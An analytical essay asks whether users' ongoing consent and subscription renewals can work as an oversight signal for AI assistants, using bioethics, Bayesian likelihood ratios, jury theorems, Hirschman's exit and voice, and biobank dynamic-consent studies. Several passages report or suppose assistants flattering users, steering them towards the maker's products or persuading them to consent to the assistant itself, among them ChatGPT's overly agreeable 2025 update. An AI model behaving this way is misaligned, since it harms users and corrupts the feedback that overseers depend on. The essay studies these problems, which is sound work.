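# Can ongoing user consent serve as a meaningful oversight signal for AI assistants?

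## What consent is, and what it would have to show

An AI assistant is a system built on a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that answers questions, gives advice or acts for a user. An assistant that takes actions with tools, such as sending an email or booking a car, is an agent. Users accept terms of service, let a company keep their conversations, approve purchases and pay for another month. Companies gather these agreements for legal and practical reasons, but the agreements also seem to provide information about the product. If millions of people know what an assistant does, could stop using it, and still agree each time they are asked, perhaps it is serving them well, and if many began to refuse, something may have gone wrong with it.

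Whether that inference holds depends first on what consent is. Doctors, lawyers and moral philosophers have worked on this question for decades, mostly with surgery and clinical trials in mind, and their answers apply only partly to software.

### Capacity, information, voluntariness

Informed consent is a voluntary agreement by a competent person who understands what matters about the thing agreed to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a survey of the debate in medical ethics, treats the term as shorthand for three conditions: the person must have the capacity to decide, have enough information, and choose voluntarily. A person consents to someone else doing a particular thing, under a particular description, so a patient who agrees to an examination has not agreed to whatever else the doctor might do in the same appointment.

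The information condition is hard to specify. Courts have used three standards for what a doctor must tell a patient: what doctors customarily disclose, what a reasonable patient would find relevant, or what this particular patient would find relevant given her own aims. Disclosure also doesn't guarantee understanding. Even after an explanation in plain language, many people who join clinical trials don't understand that they may receive a placebo, or that the trial's purpose is to produce knowledge, not to treat them. They tend to overestimate the benefits and underestimate the risks, which is part of what bioethicists call the therapeutic misconception.

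Voluntariness has its own borderline cases. Most philosophers define coercion as a threat to make someone seriously worse off unless she agrees. They disagree about whether consent is voluntary in "no choice" situations, where nobody makes a threat but every alternative to a bad offer is worse. A poor man who can get a life-saving drug only by joining an unpleasant trial is in that position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a rich woman whose only effective medicine has nasty side effects is too, and hardly anyone thinks it wrong to give her the medicine.

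*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a book-length study written largely at Google DeepMind, uses the same three conditions. It takes them from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's standard bioethics textbook and interprets "voluntary" narrowly, to mean not controlled by others. It leaves open three questions about applying them to technology: who has the capacity for which decisions, what features of a relationship could coerce someone into agreeing, and how much information valid consent needs and in what form.

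### Authorisation and evidence

Consent has two functions. One is to authorise, which means making permissible an act that would otherwise wrong someone. For example, a patient's consent makes a surgeon's cut treatment rather than battery. Some philosophers speak of the moral "magic" of consent for this reason, and Hugging Face's *From Hippocrates to AI* (2025), a short essay on the history of the idea, likens it to a gate that one person opens to let another through.

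Consent can also be evidence of what a person judges good. John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of this idea in *On Liberty* (1859), while discussing whether someone may sell himself into slavery. He wrote that a man's voluntary choice is evidence that the thing he chooses is "desirable, or at least endurable, to him". Once a man has sold himself and cannot leave, his staying no longer creates a presumption in favour of his position. For Mill, the evidence comes from staying while free to leave, so an agreement that people can end at any time looks more informative than a signature. But Mill claimed only that what a person chooses is at least endurable to him, and he may merely be putting up with it.

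Consent can authorise an act without being evidence that the person has weighed it up. A patient might receive a clear and simple explanation of an operation, not bother to follow it, and sign the consent form anyway. Several philosophers hold that her consent is valid, because the surgeon gave her a fair opportunity to understand and did not deceive her. If they are right, the operation may go ahead, even though her signature is no evidence of how she weighs the benefits against the risks, since she never weighed them.

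Evidence can also exist without authorisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility of patients refusing a treatment that a highly reliable algorithm predicts they would be glad to have had. The prediction might be excellent evidence of what such a patient will come to judge good, but it doesn't give the doctor permission to proceed. Beauchamp and Childress's seven elements of consent, which Encyclopedia.com's article *Informed Consent* reproduces, likewise separate deciding in favour of a plan from authorising it.

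Authorising an act and providing evidence call for different tests of consent. Whether consent authorised an act depends largely on the conduct of whoever asked for it, including whether they disclosed the risks, lied, or made threats. Its value as evidence depends on what went on in the mind of the person who gave it. A company could therefore run a faultless consent procedure and learn almost nothing from the answers. The same distinction applies to refusals. When a patient refuses a safe operation because he has misunderstood a medical fact, current practice forbids his doctors to operate against his will, so his refusal has full authority even though it has very little value as evidence. Most writing on valid consent is about authorisation, so a conclusion that consent is good enough in that sense does not settle whether anyone can learn from it.

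### Things that resemble consent

Several other things that users do are easy to mistake for consent.

Continued use does not by itself show consent. Someone who opens an assistant every morning may do so out of satisfaction, habit or an employer's instructions, and nobody asks on any of those mornings whether they agree. Silence can count as agreement when both sides understand what a gesture means, as when a patient holds out an arm to a nurse with a syringe, but opening an app has no such settled meaning.

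A thumbs-up rates an answer the assistant has already given and doesn't permit anything. A stated preference ("I would rather have blunt advice") describes what someone wants without authorising any particular action. Researchers also infer preferences from behaviour, but these revealed preferences fall well short of informed agreement. A person can click on a link that neither benefits her nor reflects her values. Gabriel and colleagues warn that revealed preferences may be "underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive", where "adaptive" means that people have come to want what happens to be on offer.

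Acquiescence is the state most easily confused with consent. A user who clicks a button just to dismiss the fifth pop-up of the day has only stopped resisting, though a log file will record the click as consent. The difference may not matter legally, but it is crucial for anyone who hopes to learn from the log.

### What assistants ask people to agree to

Assistants and the companies behind them ask users for at least five kinds of agreement, and users are much better placed to judge some than others.

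| Object of consent | When the question usually comes | What the user can know at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | At sign-up, and after some changes | Whatever the text contains, if the user reads it |
| Use of data, such as training on conversations | At sign-up or in the settings | The kind of data; seldom all its later uses |
| A feature such as memory, which carries details from one conversation to the next | When the feature arrives, or in the settings | Its purpose; its effects only after some weeks |
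| A single action by an agent | Just before the agent acts | The action and often its price |
| Renewal of a subscription | At the end of a paid period | The user's own experience so far |

*Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (Seymour, Coté and Such, 2023), a study of spoken consent, reproduces a sample dialogue that Amazon wrote for Alexa developers, in which the voice assistant asks a user for consent twice within a minute. The user asks a ride-hailing service for a car to the Space Needle. Alexa first asks whether the service may have the user's name, location and mobile number, and the user approves. It then quotes fifteen dollars and a ten-minute wait and asks whether to book. Consent to the booking is about as strong as evidence from consent gets, because the user knows the price and the destination and will soon find out whether the car turned up. Consent to sharing the data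 is much weaker evidence, because the user hears what the service wants and why, but not how long it will keep the number or who else will see it. The user also has only eight seconds to answer. *Can you meaningfully consent in eight seconds?* (2022) takes its title from this limit, which Seymour and colleagues count as pressure on a choice that ought to be free.

European data-protection law sets a higher standard for consent, at least on paper. It defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication" of a person's wishes, and requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. But consent is only one of six legal grounds for processing personal data; another is performing a contract. A company may therefore do a good deal with users' data without asking for their consent, which leaves no answers to study.

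Renewal here means saying yes again when asked. A monthly card payment that goes through automatically unless the customer remembers to stop it counts as continued use, not renewal, because nobody asked the customer. Refusal means saying no when asked, and withdrawal means ending an earlier consent without waiting to be asked.

### Consent that continues

One-time consent suits AI assistants badly. Hugging Face's essay describes a "consent gap" in which someone who clicks "I agree" on a data notice allows uses that neither side could have listed at the time. Gabriel and colleagues argue that a general-purpose assistant can become involved in so many parts of a person's life that nobody could foresee the implications at first use, and that many people do not read the terms anyway. They want developers to help users understand how a long relationship with an assistant may shape their behaviour,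 beliefs and values, and to keep asking users to choose what it does. One model they suggest is shared decision-making in medicine, which combines the doctor's expertise with the patient's own aims and circumstances.

They say that continuous respect for a user's autonomy has to be weighed against "usability and overtaxing users", and they leave the right balance to future research. They do not conclude that assistants should simply ask more often. They want consent protocols chiefly to protect the user's autonomy, particularly against emotional dependence that a company or an assistant might exploit. They do not address whether a developer could learn anything about the assistant from users' answers.

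*Informed Digital Consent for Use of AI Systems* (Hine, 2021) proposes a more detailed scheme. Hine had news feeds and recommender systems in mind, not chatbots, and modeled the scheme on the "yes means yes" rules on sexual consent that many American universities teach. Those rules treat consent as affirmative, informed and a continuing dialogue. Each new activity needs a new agreement, and either person can withdraw at any time. Under Hine's scheme, a company could not make people accept an AI system as a condition of using a service that works without it. Users would take a short educational module and show that they understood the system's likely effects on them. They would take refreshers about once a year and after major updates, or more often for riskier services, and could leave at each one. The scheme borrows from dynamic consent, a model from medical research in which participants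 follow a study through an online platform and can change their choices. An outside body would oversee the teaching and fine companies that broke the rules.

Hine acknowledges the obstacles. Facebook alone had 2.7 billion monthly users in 2020, spanning every language and level of schooling. Google changes its search ranking so often that teaching users about each change would be absurd. Hine also thinks a legal definition of digital consent that works across the world is extremely unlikely.

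The comparison with sex also fits poorly when users cannot notice the harm, which matters for oversight. A person in a sexual encounter knows from moment to moment whether she wants it to continue, so a right to stop at any time protects her well. A reader whose news feed is slowly hardening his opinions may feel no wish to stop, so a right to withdraw does little to protect him. Hine therefore adds a duty to prevent harm. A platform that detects that a user's feed is becoming narrower and more polarised must warn him, invite him to reconsider, and take measures of its own, even if he accepted the risk beforehand, because accepting a risk is different from accepting the harm. This duty is sensible, but it requires the platform to detect the harm by some means other than the user's consent, which in Hine's scheme protects autonomy but does not detect harm.

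### Oversight signals and alignment

To serve as a check on an assistant, consent would have to be an oversight signal, meaning an observation that differs in a known way between good and bad behaviour by a system, and that someone able to correct the system will act on. Cancellations, for example, would qualify only if users cancelled noticeably more often when an assistant treated them worse, and if people at the company studied the cancellations and had the power to change the model.

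A case from 2025 shows how observation can fail even when correction works. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) acknowledged that an update earlier that year had made ChatGPT too agreeable, so that it sometimes told people what sounded nice instead of what would help them. OpenAI withdrew the update, changed how it used feedback, and promised to look at long-term usefulness and not only "whether you liked the answer in the moment". The observation was weak because people can like an answer for being agreeable as well as for being right.

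The consent signal is supposed to track alignment, the degree to which a system pursues what its users and others affected would want on reflection, as distinct from what they happen to click. Gabriel and colleagues treat alignment as a relation among four parties (the assistant, its user, its developer and society) and call a system misaligned when it disproportionately favours one at the expense of another. Under this definition, an assistant is misaligned if it manipulates users for its developer's profit or helps its user dominate other people.

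### The argument to be tested

Companies already reason from users' choices to the quality of their products. In the same post, OpenAI wrote that it tracks how regularly people come back to ChatGPT, and that it takes their return as a sign of the product's usefulness. The next sentence reads "Our goals are aligned with yours", and the one after it explains that people whom ChatGPT really helps will want to subscribe for the long term. Strictly, this claims only that helpful assistants win subscribers. It does not follow that an assistant with many subscribers is helpful, because unhelpful ones may win subscribers too. To get from the yes back to the benefit, one needs to rule out the other reasons that people have for saying yes. Spelled out in full, for consent that an assistant's makers seek again and again with fresh information, the argument has five premises:

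1. Users know what matters about the assistant, including its risks.
2. They attend to the question each time they face it.
3. They judge independently of the assistant.
4. They can refuse at a bearable cost.
5. They bear the risks themselves.

Therefore, when users renew, the assistant's benefits exceed its risks.

Each premise rules out an alternative explanation for why someone said yes. Without knowledge, people may agree because nobody told them about the danger or because they misunderstood what they were told. Without attention, they agree because it is the quickest way back to what they were doing, and careful wording of the question doesn't help.

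The requirement that consent be independent of the assistant's influence has no close parallel in most purchases, because most products can't talk to their owners about whether to keep them. An assistant may be the user's source of information about the assistant itself, and it may have spent months influencing what he wants and whom he trusts. If it has talked him into consenting, his consent partly reflects how persuasive it is.

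It matters that users can bear the consequences of refusing because, as Mill argued, staying is informative only if a person could leave. The man who joins the trial to get the drug may well give valid consent, but his agreement shows only that he prefers the trial to dying. For users of an assistant, the consequences of refusing include disruption to work that depends on it and the effort of breaking a habit, since people often continue doing things they themselves judge bad for them. Mill observed that sellers of alcohol have a financial interest in encouraging excess, and a firm that relies on subscriptions has a comparable interest in keeping people from leaving.

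The last premise is that the users who consent are also the people who bear the risks. If the risks fall on people who never used the assistant, users can weigh their own benefits and risks correctly and still approve of something that does more harm than good.

Each premise can be partly true. Users may know only some of what matters and pay only partial attention, which makes their consent weaker evidence but not worthless. How weak it can be and still be useful also depends on which conclusion someone wants to draw from it, and the word "therefore" above covers three conclusions.

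**Users judge that the benefits exceed the risks.** Consent supports this claim only if users have some knowledge, pay attention, decide independently and have a real option to refuse. Because the claim is about their opinion, it can be true even if that opinion is mistaken.

**The benefits do exceed the risks.** Consent supports this conclusion only if users are also right. The usual argument, familiar from Mill and repeated in medical ethics, is that people are typically the best judges of their own good and care about it more than any expert does. That is plausible for whether an assistant saves time or is pleasant to deal with. The therapeutic misconception is a reason to doubt it where risks are statistical or technical, because trial participants misjudge such risks even after someone has explained them in person. The conclusion also needs the premise about who bears the risks, unless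 it is only about users.

A user's decision to renew a subscription does not show that the assistant is aligned. Gabriel and colleagues distinguish trust in an assistant's competence, its ability to do what people expect of it, from trust in its alignment, and a renewal does not separate the two. An assistant that writes excellent code but occasionally steers its user towards its maker's other products may be well worth the money while being somewhat misaligned. A perfectly loyal assistant that writes poor code will lose customers despite being aligned.

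Users' consent may also be a weak check on alignment because many of the risks are hard for them to assess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar problem in research on anonymised health records, where the main danger to patients is a breach of data security. It suggests that asking each patient for consent may be ineffective protection, since few people could assess such a technical risk, and that legal and technical safeguards work better, along with democratic decisions about whatever risk remains. Much of what matters about an assistant's alignment is similarly technical, including how the system would behave with more power or in situations that have not yet arisen. A user's months of satisfactory experience contain few observations of either.

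## How much information a yes or a no carries

A company that uses renewal figures to judge whether an assistant's benefits exceed its risks has to allow for the people who would renew a bad assistant too. Doctors have much the same problem with medical tests, because some healthy people test positive. Statisticians have a standard way to work out how much a test result should change a doctor's mind about whether a patient has a disease, and it applies to consent with little change.

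### Consent as a diagnostic test

The method uses odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80% corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. Bayes' theorem, an eighteenth-century result about evidence, then takes a simple form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. A result that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false has a ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged and is no evidence for the claim (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayes’ Theorem*, 2003).

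*Likelihood ratios* (Parikh, Parikh and colleagues, 2009) applies the rule to glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. The form it discusses affects about 2.5% of south Indians over forty. A laser scan is positive for roughly 60% of people with the disease and 3% of people without it, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 20. The test is strong, but because the disease is rare, a positive scan on its own raises the probability of disease only to a little over a third.

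Consent is treated here as evidence for the claim that an assistant's benefits to its users exceed its risks to them. Suppose an observer starts out 80% confident of that claim. The renewal rates in the table are illustrative, as are all figures in this section without a named source. Inattentive users click through the question, while attentive users know the main facts and think before they answer.

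| Users | Answer | How often, if benefits exceed risks | How often, if they do not | Likelihood ratio | 80% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive | Yes | 99% | 97% | 1.02 | 80.3% |
| Inattentive | No | 1% | 3% | 0.33 | 57% |
| Attentive | Yes | 95% | 40% | 2.4 | 90% |
| Attentive | No | 5% | 60% | 0.08 | 25% |

A yes from an inattentive user carries almost no information. Its ratio is barely above 1, and the doctors' rule of thumb reproduced by Parikh and colleagues classes any ratio between 1 and 2 as a minimal increase. Even an attentive user's yes counts only as a small increase. A no is more informative in both groups, because most people renew whether or not the assistant is good for them. *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* gives a scale for ratios below 1, on which an inattentive user's no is a small decrease and an attentive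 user's no is a large and often conclusive one. Refusals are also rare. With these figures, about one inattentive user in seventy and one attentive user in six would say no.

The five premises of the argument from consent all affect the same column of the table. When one fails, more users say yes to an assistant whose risks exceed its benefits. The renewal rate of a bad assistant then rises towards that of a good one, and the ratio falls towards 1. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) makes the same point about recommender systems, noting that people may return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives.

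People who disagree about an assistant can still agree on the likelihood ratio. After an attentive yes, a sceptic who starts at 20% should move to about 37%, and an optimist who starts at 80% should move to about 90%.

Finding out the true ratio is harder. Ophthalmologists can measure how well a scan works because they have another way to establish who has glaucoma. To do the same for consent, a company would need assistants that it knew from other evidence to be bad for their users, and would have to see how many users renewed anyway. Likelihood ratios also vary with the setting of a test, with earlier tests and with the patient's age and sex, according to *Advancing diagnostic certainty in Alzheimer’s disease*, so a ratio measured among programmers who pay for a coding tool might be a poor estimate for lonely teenagers.

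### Ten renewals from one habit

When a patient has had several tests, Parikh and colleagues multiply the tests' likelihood ratios. Raised eye pressure, a damaged optic disc and a positive scan together increase the probability of glaucoma from 2.5% to above 98%. If the same rule held for ten renewals by one attentive user, the renewals would multiply the odds by more than 5,000, which would be conclusive.

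The rule requires the results to be independent given the truth, meaning that one yes doesn't make the next more likely for a reason unrelated to the truth. Habit is such a reason, because somebody who stopped considering the question in January will say yes in February and March without considering it again.

In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) calculated how repeated evidence affects confidence when there is a small chance that the whole procedure is faulty. In one example, a witness at a fair police line-up picks out a guilty suspect about half the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. In a biased line-up, where the suspect stands out, the witness picks him 90% of the time whether he is guilty or not. If one line-up in a hundred is biased and the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise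 the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one in ten thousand is biased, ten witnesses who agree are weaker evidence than three, because agreement among so many makes a biased line-up more likely. Gunn and colleagues note the same intuition in the Talmud, which required the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, to acquit a defendant if all its judges condemned him.

Renewals can work the same way. Suppose half of all users consider the question each time and renew at the attentive rates above, while the other half always renew out of habit. The last column shows what an observer should infer if she doesn't know which kind of user she is looking at.

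| Renewals in a row | Probability if every yes is a fresh, attentive decision | Probability if half of users renew from habit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.5% | 84.8% |
| 2 | 95.8% | 86.8% |
| 4 | 99.2% | 87.6% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 86.5% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 84.5% |

Ten renewals are slightly weaker evidence than two. Attentive users occasionally refuse even a good assistant, so a long unbroken run suggests that the user isn't deciding at all, and the probability that the assistant is good drifts back towards its starting value of 80%. The point at which more renewals start to lower the probability depends on the invented figures. But as long as some users renew whatever happens, repetition alone cannot keep raising it indefinitely.

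### When the harm is attractive

So far we have assumed that a bad assistant loses at least a few more users than a good one. But if the trait that makes an assistant harmful also makes it pleasant, as flattery might, users may renew the harmful version more often than the harmless one.

Suppose users renew a good assistant 90% of the time and a harmful but attractive one 96% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a yes, good to harmful, is then 0.94, so a single renewal lowers an observer's confidence that the assistant is good from 80% to 79%. Ten independent renewals lower it to 68%. A single refusal has a ratio of 2.5 and raises it from 80% to 91%. An observer who treated renewals as evidence that the assistant is good would become more confident when they should become less so, and collecting more data would increase the error.

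Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), model how this can happen on a platform that serves one item after another. They divide the user into a deliberate side, which cares whether the time is well spent, and an impulsive side, which wants the next item. Each item takes time that the deliberate side values at W. While the content is worthwhile, each item brings an average benefit of v, and the content stays worthwhile from one step to the next with probability q. On average, the worthwhile phase therefore lasts 1/(1 − q) steps and yields a net benefit of (v − W)/(1 − q). After that, the impulsive side keeps going at each step with probability p, which they call "moreishness", and the deliberate side loses W each time.

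If p is zero, longer sessions mean happier users, so a company that maximises engagement also serves them. If p is above zero, a long session can come from valuable or moreish content, and its length does not show which. OpenAI recognises part of this difficulty when it writes that less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked.

The same model also offers some support for consent. In it, the deliberate side decides whether to visit the platform, accounting for the expected loss from moreishness. A renewal question asked when people are calm might therefore be more informative than hours of use. This only works if the harm appeals to impulse alone. A user whose assistant has persuaded her that she is usually right may also approve of it on reflection.

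### From one user to a hundred thousand

Companies rarely need to draw conclusions from a single renewal because they see thousands at a time, and in such numbers even inattentive answers are informative. A hundred separate inattentive users of a good assistant should produce about ninety-nine yeses and one no. Together, these answers multiply the odds that the assistant is good by 2.5, raising confidence from 80% to 91%. If the assistant is bad, the expected result is ninety-seven yeses and three noes, which lowers confidence from 80% to about 52%.

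For this to work, the observer has to count the yeses as well as the noes. An analyst who ignored each yes as too weak to matter and recorded only the refusals would grow steadily more pessimistic about every assistant, however good. *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs* (2023) describes how, more generally, people who discard weak evidence can be left with evidence that mostly points one way whatever the truth is, which an ideal reasoner would recognize as uninformative.

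If a hundred thousand users each renew independently with a probability of 99%, chance will seldom move the monthly total by more than about a hundred. A fall to 97% would mean two thousand fewer renewals, which is far too many to be explained by chance.

Two other uncertainties do not shrink as the number of users grows. The first is whether the renewal rate would fall at all if the assistant became worse for people. The 97% figure was an assumption, and if the true figure for a bad assistant is 99%, even a hundred million renewals would not be enough to tell it from a good one. The second is why the rate fell. A price rise, the end of the university year or a better rival could each lower the rate by two percentage points. If such things regularly move the rate by that much, a two-point fall is ordinary, however many users there are.

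Many users can leave an AI product at once for reasons that may have little to do with the product. In early 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply its models to the US Department of War, after Anthropic refused terms that it thought would permit mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* (Ekpotu, 2026) reports that Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as the day before. Anthropic's Claude took first place in Apple's App Store. *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that people had spent the preceding days posting "Cancel ChatGPT" on Reddit and X, with guides to deleting an account. Their complaint was about the contract, not ChatGPT's answers. Claude's rise was also partly due to Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements,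 after which it had entered the top ten from 42nd place.

The uninstalls that weekend were a very poor measure of how well ChatGPT served its users, which is what a renewal is supposed to indicate. The people who left may have been making a sensible judgement, but about the company or about risks to others.

### Why a large crowd can be wrong

In 1785, the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published a well-known argument that large groups get things right even when their members are barely competent. Suppose a question has a correct answer, each person is more likely than not to find it, and their chances of being right are independent. Then the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. If 1,001 independent judges are each right 52% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

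Under Condorcet's theorem, approval from a popular assistant's users, who may number in the millions, is strong evidence of safety only if each user is right more than half the time. If the same 1,001 judges are each right only 48% of the time, the majority is right about 10% of the time, and a larger group does worse still. A small shared tendency to overrate a pleasant assistant is enough to push users' accuracy below 50%.

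Independence is the less plausible assumption. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it "notoriously violated". People who have never met can vote in secret and still make the same mistake for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists common causes of correlated errors, such as shared evidence, shared concepts, or even the heat in the room. Users of one assistant read the same product announcements and see the same reassuring notice on the renewal screen, so if the notice omits a risk, none of them will learn about it there.

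Some theorists model dependence with an "opinion leader" whose view each person copies with some probability. An assistant that millions of people consult could be such an opinion leader, including on how good the assistant itself is.

Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem allows for common causes. It assumes only that circumstances more often help people judge correctly than mislead them. Larger groups then still do better than smaller ones, but the probability that the majority is right levels off below certainty. Its limit is the probability that the shared circumstances are helpful, plus half the probability that they are neutral. If there is a 20% chance that what users have in common misleads them, and it otherwise helps them, no crowd can be more than 80% reliable. Asking ten million users instead of ten thousand would add almost nothing, but giving them all better information would raise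 the limit.

The theorem also assumes a single question with a single right answer. An assistant might help nine users in ten slightly and severely harm the tenth. If all ten judged their own case correctly, 90% would renew, but the total harm could still exceed the total benefit.

### The users who have gone

Renewal figures leave out everyone who has already left, so using them to judge all users introduces survivorship bias.

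The bias can make an unchanged assistant appear to improve. Suppose 10,000 people sign up for an assistant that helps half of them and harms the other half. Each month, 5% of the helped users and 30% of the harmed users leave. The renewal rate in the first month is 82.5%. After six months, about 3,700 of the helped users and fewer than 600 of the harmed users remain, and the renewal rate has risen to nearly 92%. A survey of the remaining users would show that 86% were better off, compared with 50% of everyone who signed up.

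*Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) studied an AI tool that suggests code. Of about 10,696 people who tried it, 3,910 came back after the first day, and the rest of the analysis covers only them. That sample is reasonable for learning how regular users edit the suggestions, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether the tool was any good, because it leaves out the opinions of nearly two thirds of the people who tried it.

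*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) gives a rough idea of how strongly leaving is related to dissatisfaction. It scored the sentiment of developers' prompts to an AI tool and checked who was still using the tool some weeks later. Those who had left had written more negative prompts, as one would expect if unhappy people leave first. But the correlation between sentiment and return was only 0.15, so sentiment accounted for about 2% of the variation in who came back. This suggests that whether people stay depends mostly on other things. The study measured mood in prompts, not benefits and risks, so it can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio for consent.

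### Leaving and complaining

A company could learn more from departures if it knew the reasons for them. The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this problem in a 1970 book about how people respond when a firm or organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, an article that revisits the book, Hirschman (1974) contrasts the "rich and detailed" information in voice with the "bareness and blankness of silent exit".

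Exit may not even show that anyone is unhappy. Hirschman describes customers who move between equally unsatisfactory suppliers, so that each firm gains customers as fast as it loses them. If several assistants shared the same fault, their users could switch among them for years while every company's subscriber numbers held steady.

Hirschman thought voice mattered most where neither the buyer nor the seller knows what good service looks like. His example was day care for small children, which people wanted before anyone knew how best to provide it. In such a case, the main task is to educate the producer. AI assistants seem to fit this description well, since nobody has long experience of how consulting one every day affects a person. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a later discussion of Hirschman, likewise values voice as a way to tell leaders where they have gone too far and what needs to be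 done.

Hirschman also expected people to leave over matters of taste and to speak up over matters of public concern. For example, a food that tastes worse would lose customers, while a health hazard would bring protests. In the ChatGPT boycott, people both left and spoke up. Sensor Tower's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal with US Department of War* (2026) reports that one-star reviews rose by 775% on the same Saturday that uninstalls surged. The posts and guides showed why people were leaving much more clearly than the number of departures did.

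Exit and voice don't help until someone suspects a problem. Hirschman observed that people often begin to doubt a product only after accepting it without question for a long time, citing cars, some drugs and the insecticide DDT. Farmers who kept buying DDT were satisfied customers, and their repeat orders showed that it killed insects.

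## Dynamic consent in biobanks

Medical researchers have been asking people for ongoing consent for much longer than AI companies have. Since 2011, several studies have let participants view their consent choices online and change them at any time, and the researchers have counted how many did. These counts are some of the best real-world data on how people use ongoing consent.

### Samples kept for unforeseen research

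A biobank stores blood, tissue and other samples, together with the donors' health data. Researchers may use one sample many times over several decades, often for studies nobody had imagined when it was donated. This makes informed consent difficult, as Kaye, Whitley and colleagues explained in *Dynamic consent* (2014). Researchers traditionally describe a study and obtain consent before it begins, but a biobank can't describe studies that don't exist yet. Going back to every donor for each new study is slow and expensive, and some donors will have moved without leaving an address.

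Many biobanks rely instead on broad consent, a single agreement to many unspecified future uses. The donor accepts rules about who may use the samples and for what kinds of research, and an ethics committee reviews new studies on her behalf. Kaye and colleagues thought this inadequate because someone who agrees to open-ended research can't know much about what she is agreeing to, and because the main risk to her, being identified from her data, grows as researchers link more databases.

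Under the dynamic consent proposal, each participant would have an online account. She could give broad consent, ask to decide study by study, or set different rules for different kinds of research. Her choices would travel with her sample in machine-readable form, so that a laboratory abroad would know what she had permitted. She would receive updates on how researchers were using the sample, as often as she liked, and could pause them during an illness. A donor who objects to one study often has to accept it or leave the biobank altogether. With the account, she could withdraw from that study and stay in the others.

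Dynamic consent in this sense doesn't require frequent questions, since a participant can choose broad consent and never log in again. Bruns and Winkler (2024), in a critique also called *Dynamic consent*, object that supporters are often unclear about whether they are recommending software or a rule that researchers should ask participants about every study. The projects that have tried dynamic consent mostly supply the software and let participants decide whether to look at it.

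### Three platforms

The Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol (CHRIS) study recruited 13,393 adults from a rural valley in northern Italy between 2011 and 2018. Each participant came to the research centre, watched a film about the study, spoke to an assistant and filled in a consent form on a screen. Participants had to agree to some items, and anyone who still refused after an explanation could not take part. Other items were optional, such as whether to share data with outside researchers and what should happen to their samples after their death. Participants could change these choices later through a password-protected website or by phone.

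*Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022) reports that 22 people, or about one in 600, changed a choice in those seven years. The median change came 18 days after the first consent, and the latest came after more than five years. Most changes concerned medical findings about the participant or what should happen after death. Only nine concerned data sharing, which more than 98% of participants had allowed at the start. Every participant also agreed to let the biobank store samples for 30 years, but this means little because agreeing was a condition of entry.

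An Australian platform called CTRL ("control") had more trouble attracting users. Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2023, *Evaluation of CTRL*) offered it to people in a study of inherited heart conditions who had already consented in the ordinary way. Of the 600 people in the study, 91 registered. Most of those logged in only once, and one person opened the news page. The first page included a video nearly three minutes long, but registrants in one group spent an average of two and a half minutes on the page and those in the other spent less than two, so most of them can't have watched it to the end.

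The pilot also gave some evidence on whether updates lead people to reconsider. When they registered, 58 people asked for a notice every time researchers shared their data. The team later emailed 50 of them to say their data had been shared, and none logged back in as a result. They had registered and requested the messages, so they should have been more attentive than most. Perhaps they read the email and were content. Haas and colleagues treat the silence as one sign that participants weren't tired of the notices, since nobody logged in to turn them off. But anyone who was tired of the emails could have deleted them with less effort.

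A much larger Australian project, Mackenzie's Mission, used an extended version of the same platform. It offered couples a genetic test for their chance of having a child with a severe inherited condition. *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2026) analysed the choices of 18,212 people. Each could answer ten optional questions about later uses of their samples and data, and 23.5% did so. The rest gave only broad consent, on a separate page.

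We can't conclude that three quarters of participants preferred broad consent, because 91.3% of the portal users who gave no answers had never opened the page. It appeared on their dashboard as an optional item, beneath the link to their test result. Another 86 people, most of whom had had technical trouble with the portal, enrolled through a system that took them through every page in turn. The questions were also optional there, but 87% answered. All 132 people in a pilot phase who enrolled with a member of staff beside them answered too. Haas and colleagues accept that broad consent was "not necessarily an active preference".

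The placement of the page matters because the people who answered did not agree to everything. About 78% would let universities use their samples, 59% would let governments and 34% would let companies. In the pilot phase, where everybody answered, 69% of answers were yes, close to the 66% among all who answered. The people who never opened the page would therefore probably have answered similarly. If so, many of them gave broad consent to uses they would have refused if enrolment had included one more page.

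Few portal users later changed their answers. Of the 4,081 who had answered, 272 (6.7%) changed at least one answer, and 60.6% of the changes came within an hour of the first answer, when most people were probably still filling in the page. Four in five changes replaced "unsure" with a yes or a no. Only 168 of roughly 28,000 yeses changed to a no, which is the kind of change that could indicate lost confidence.

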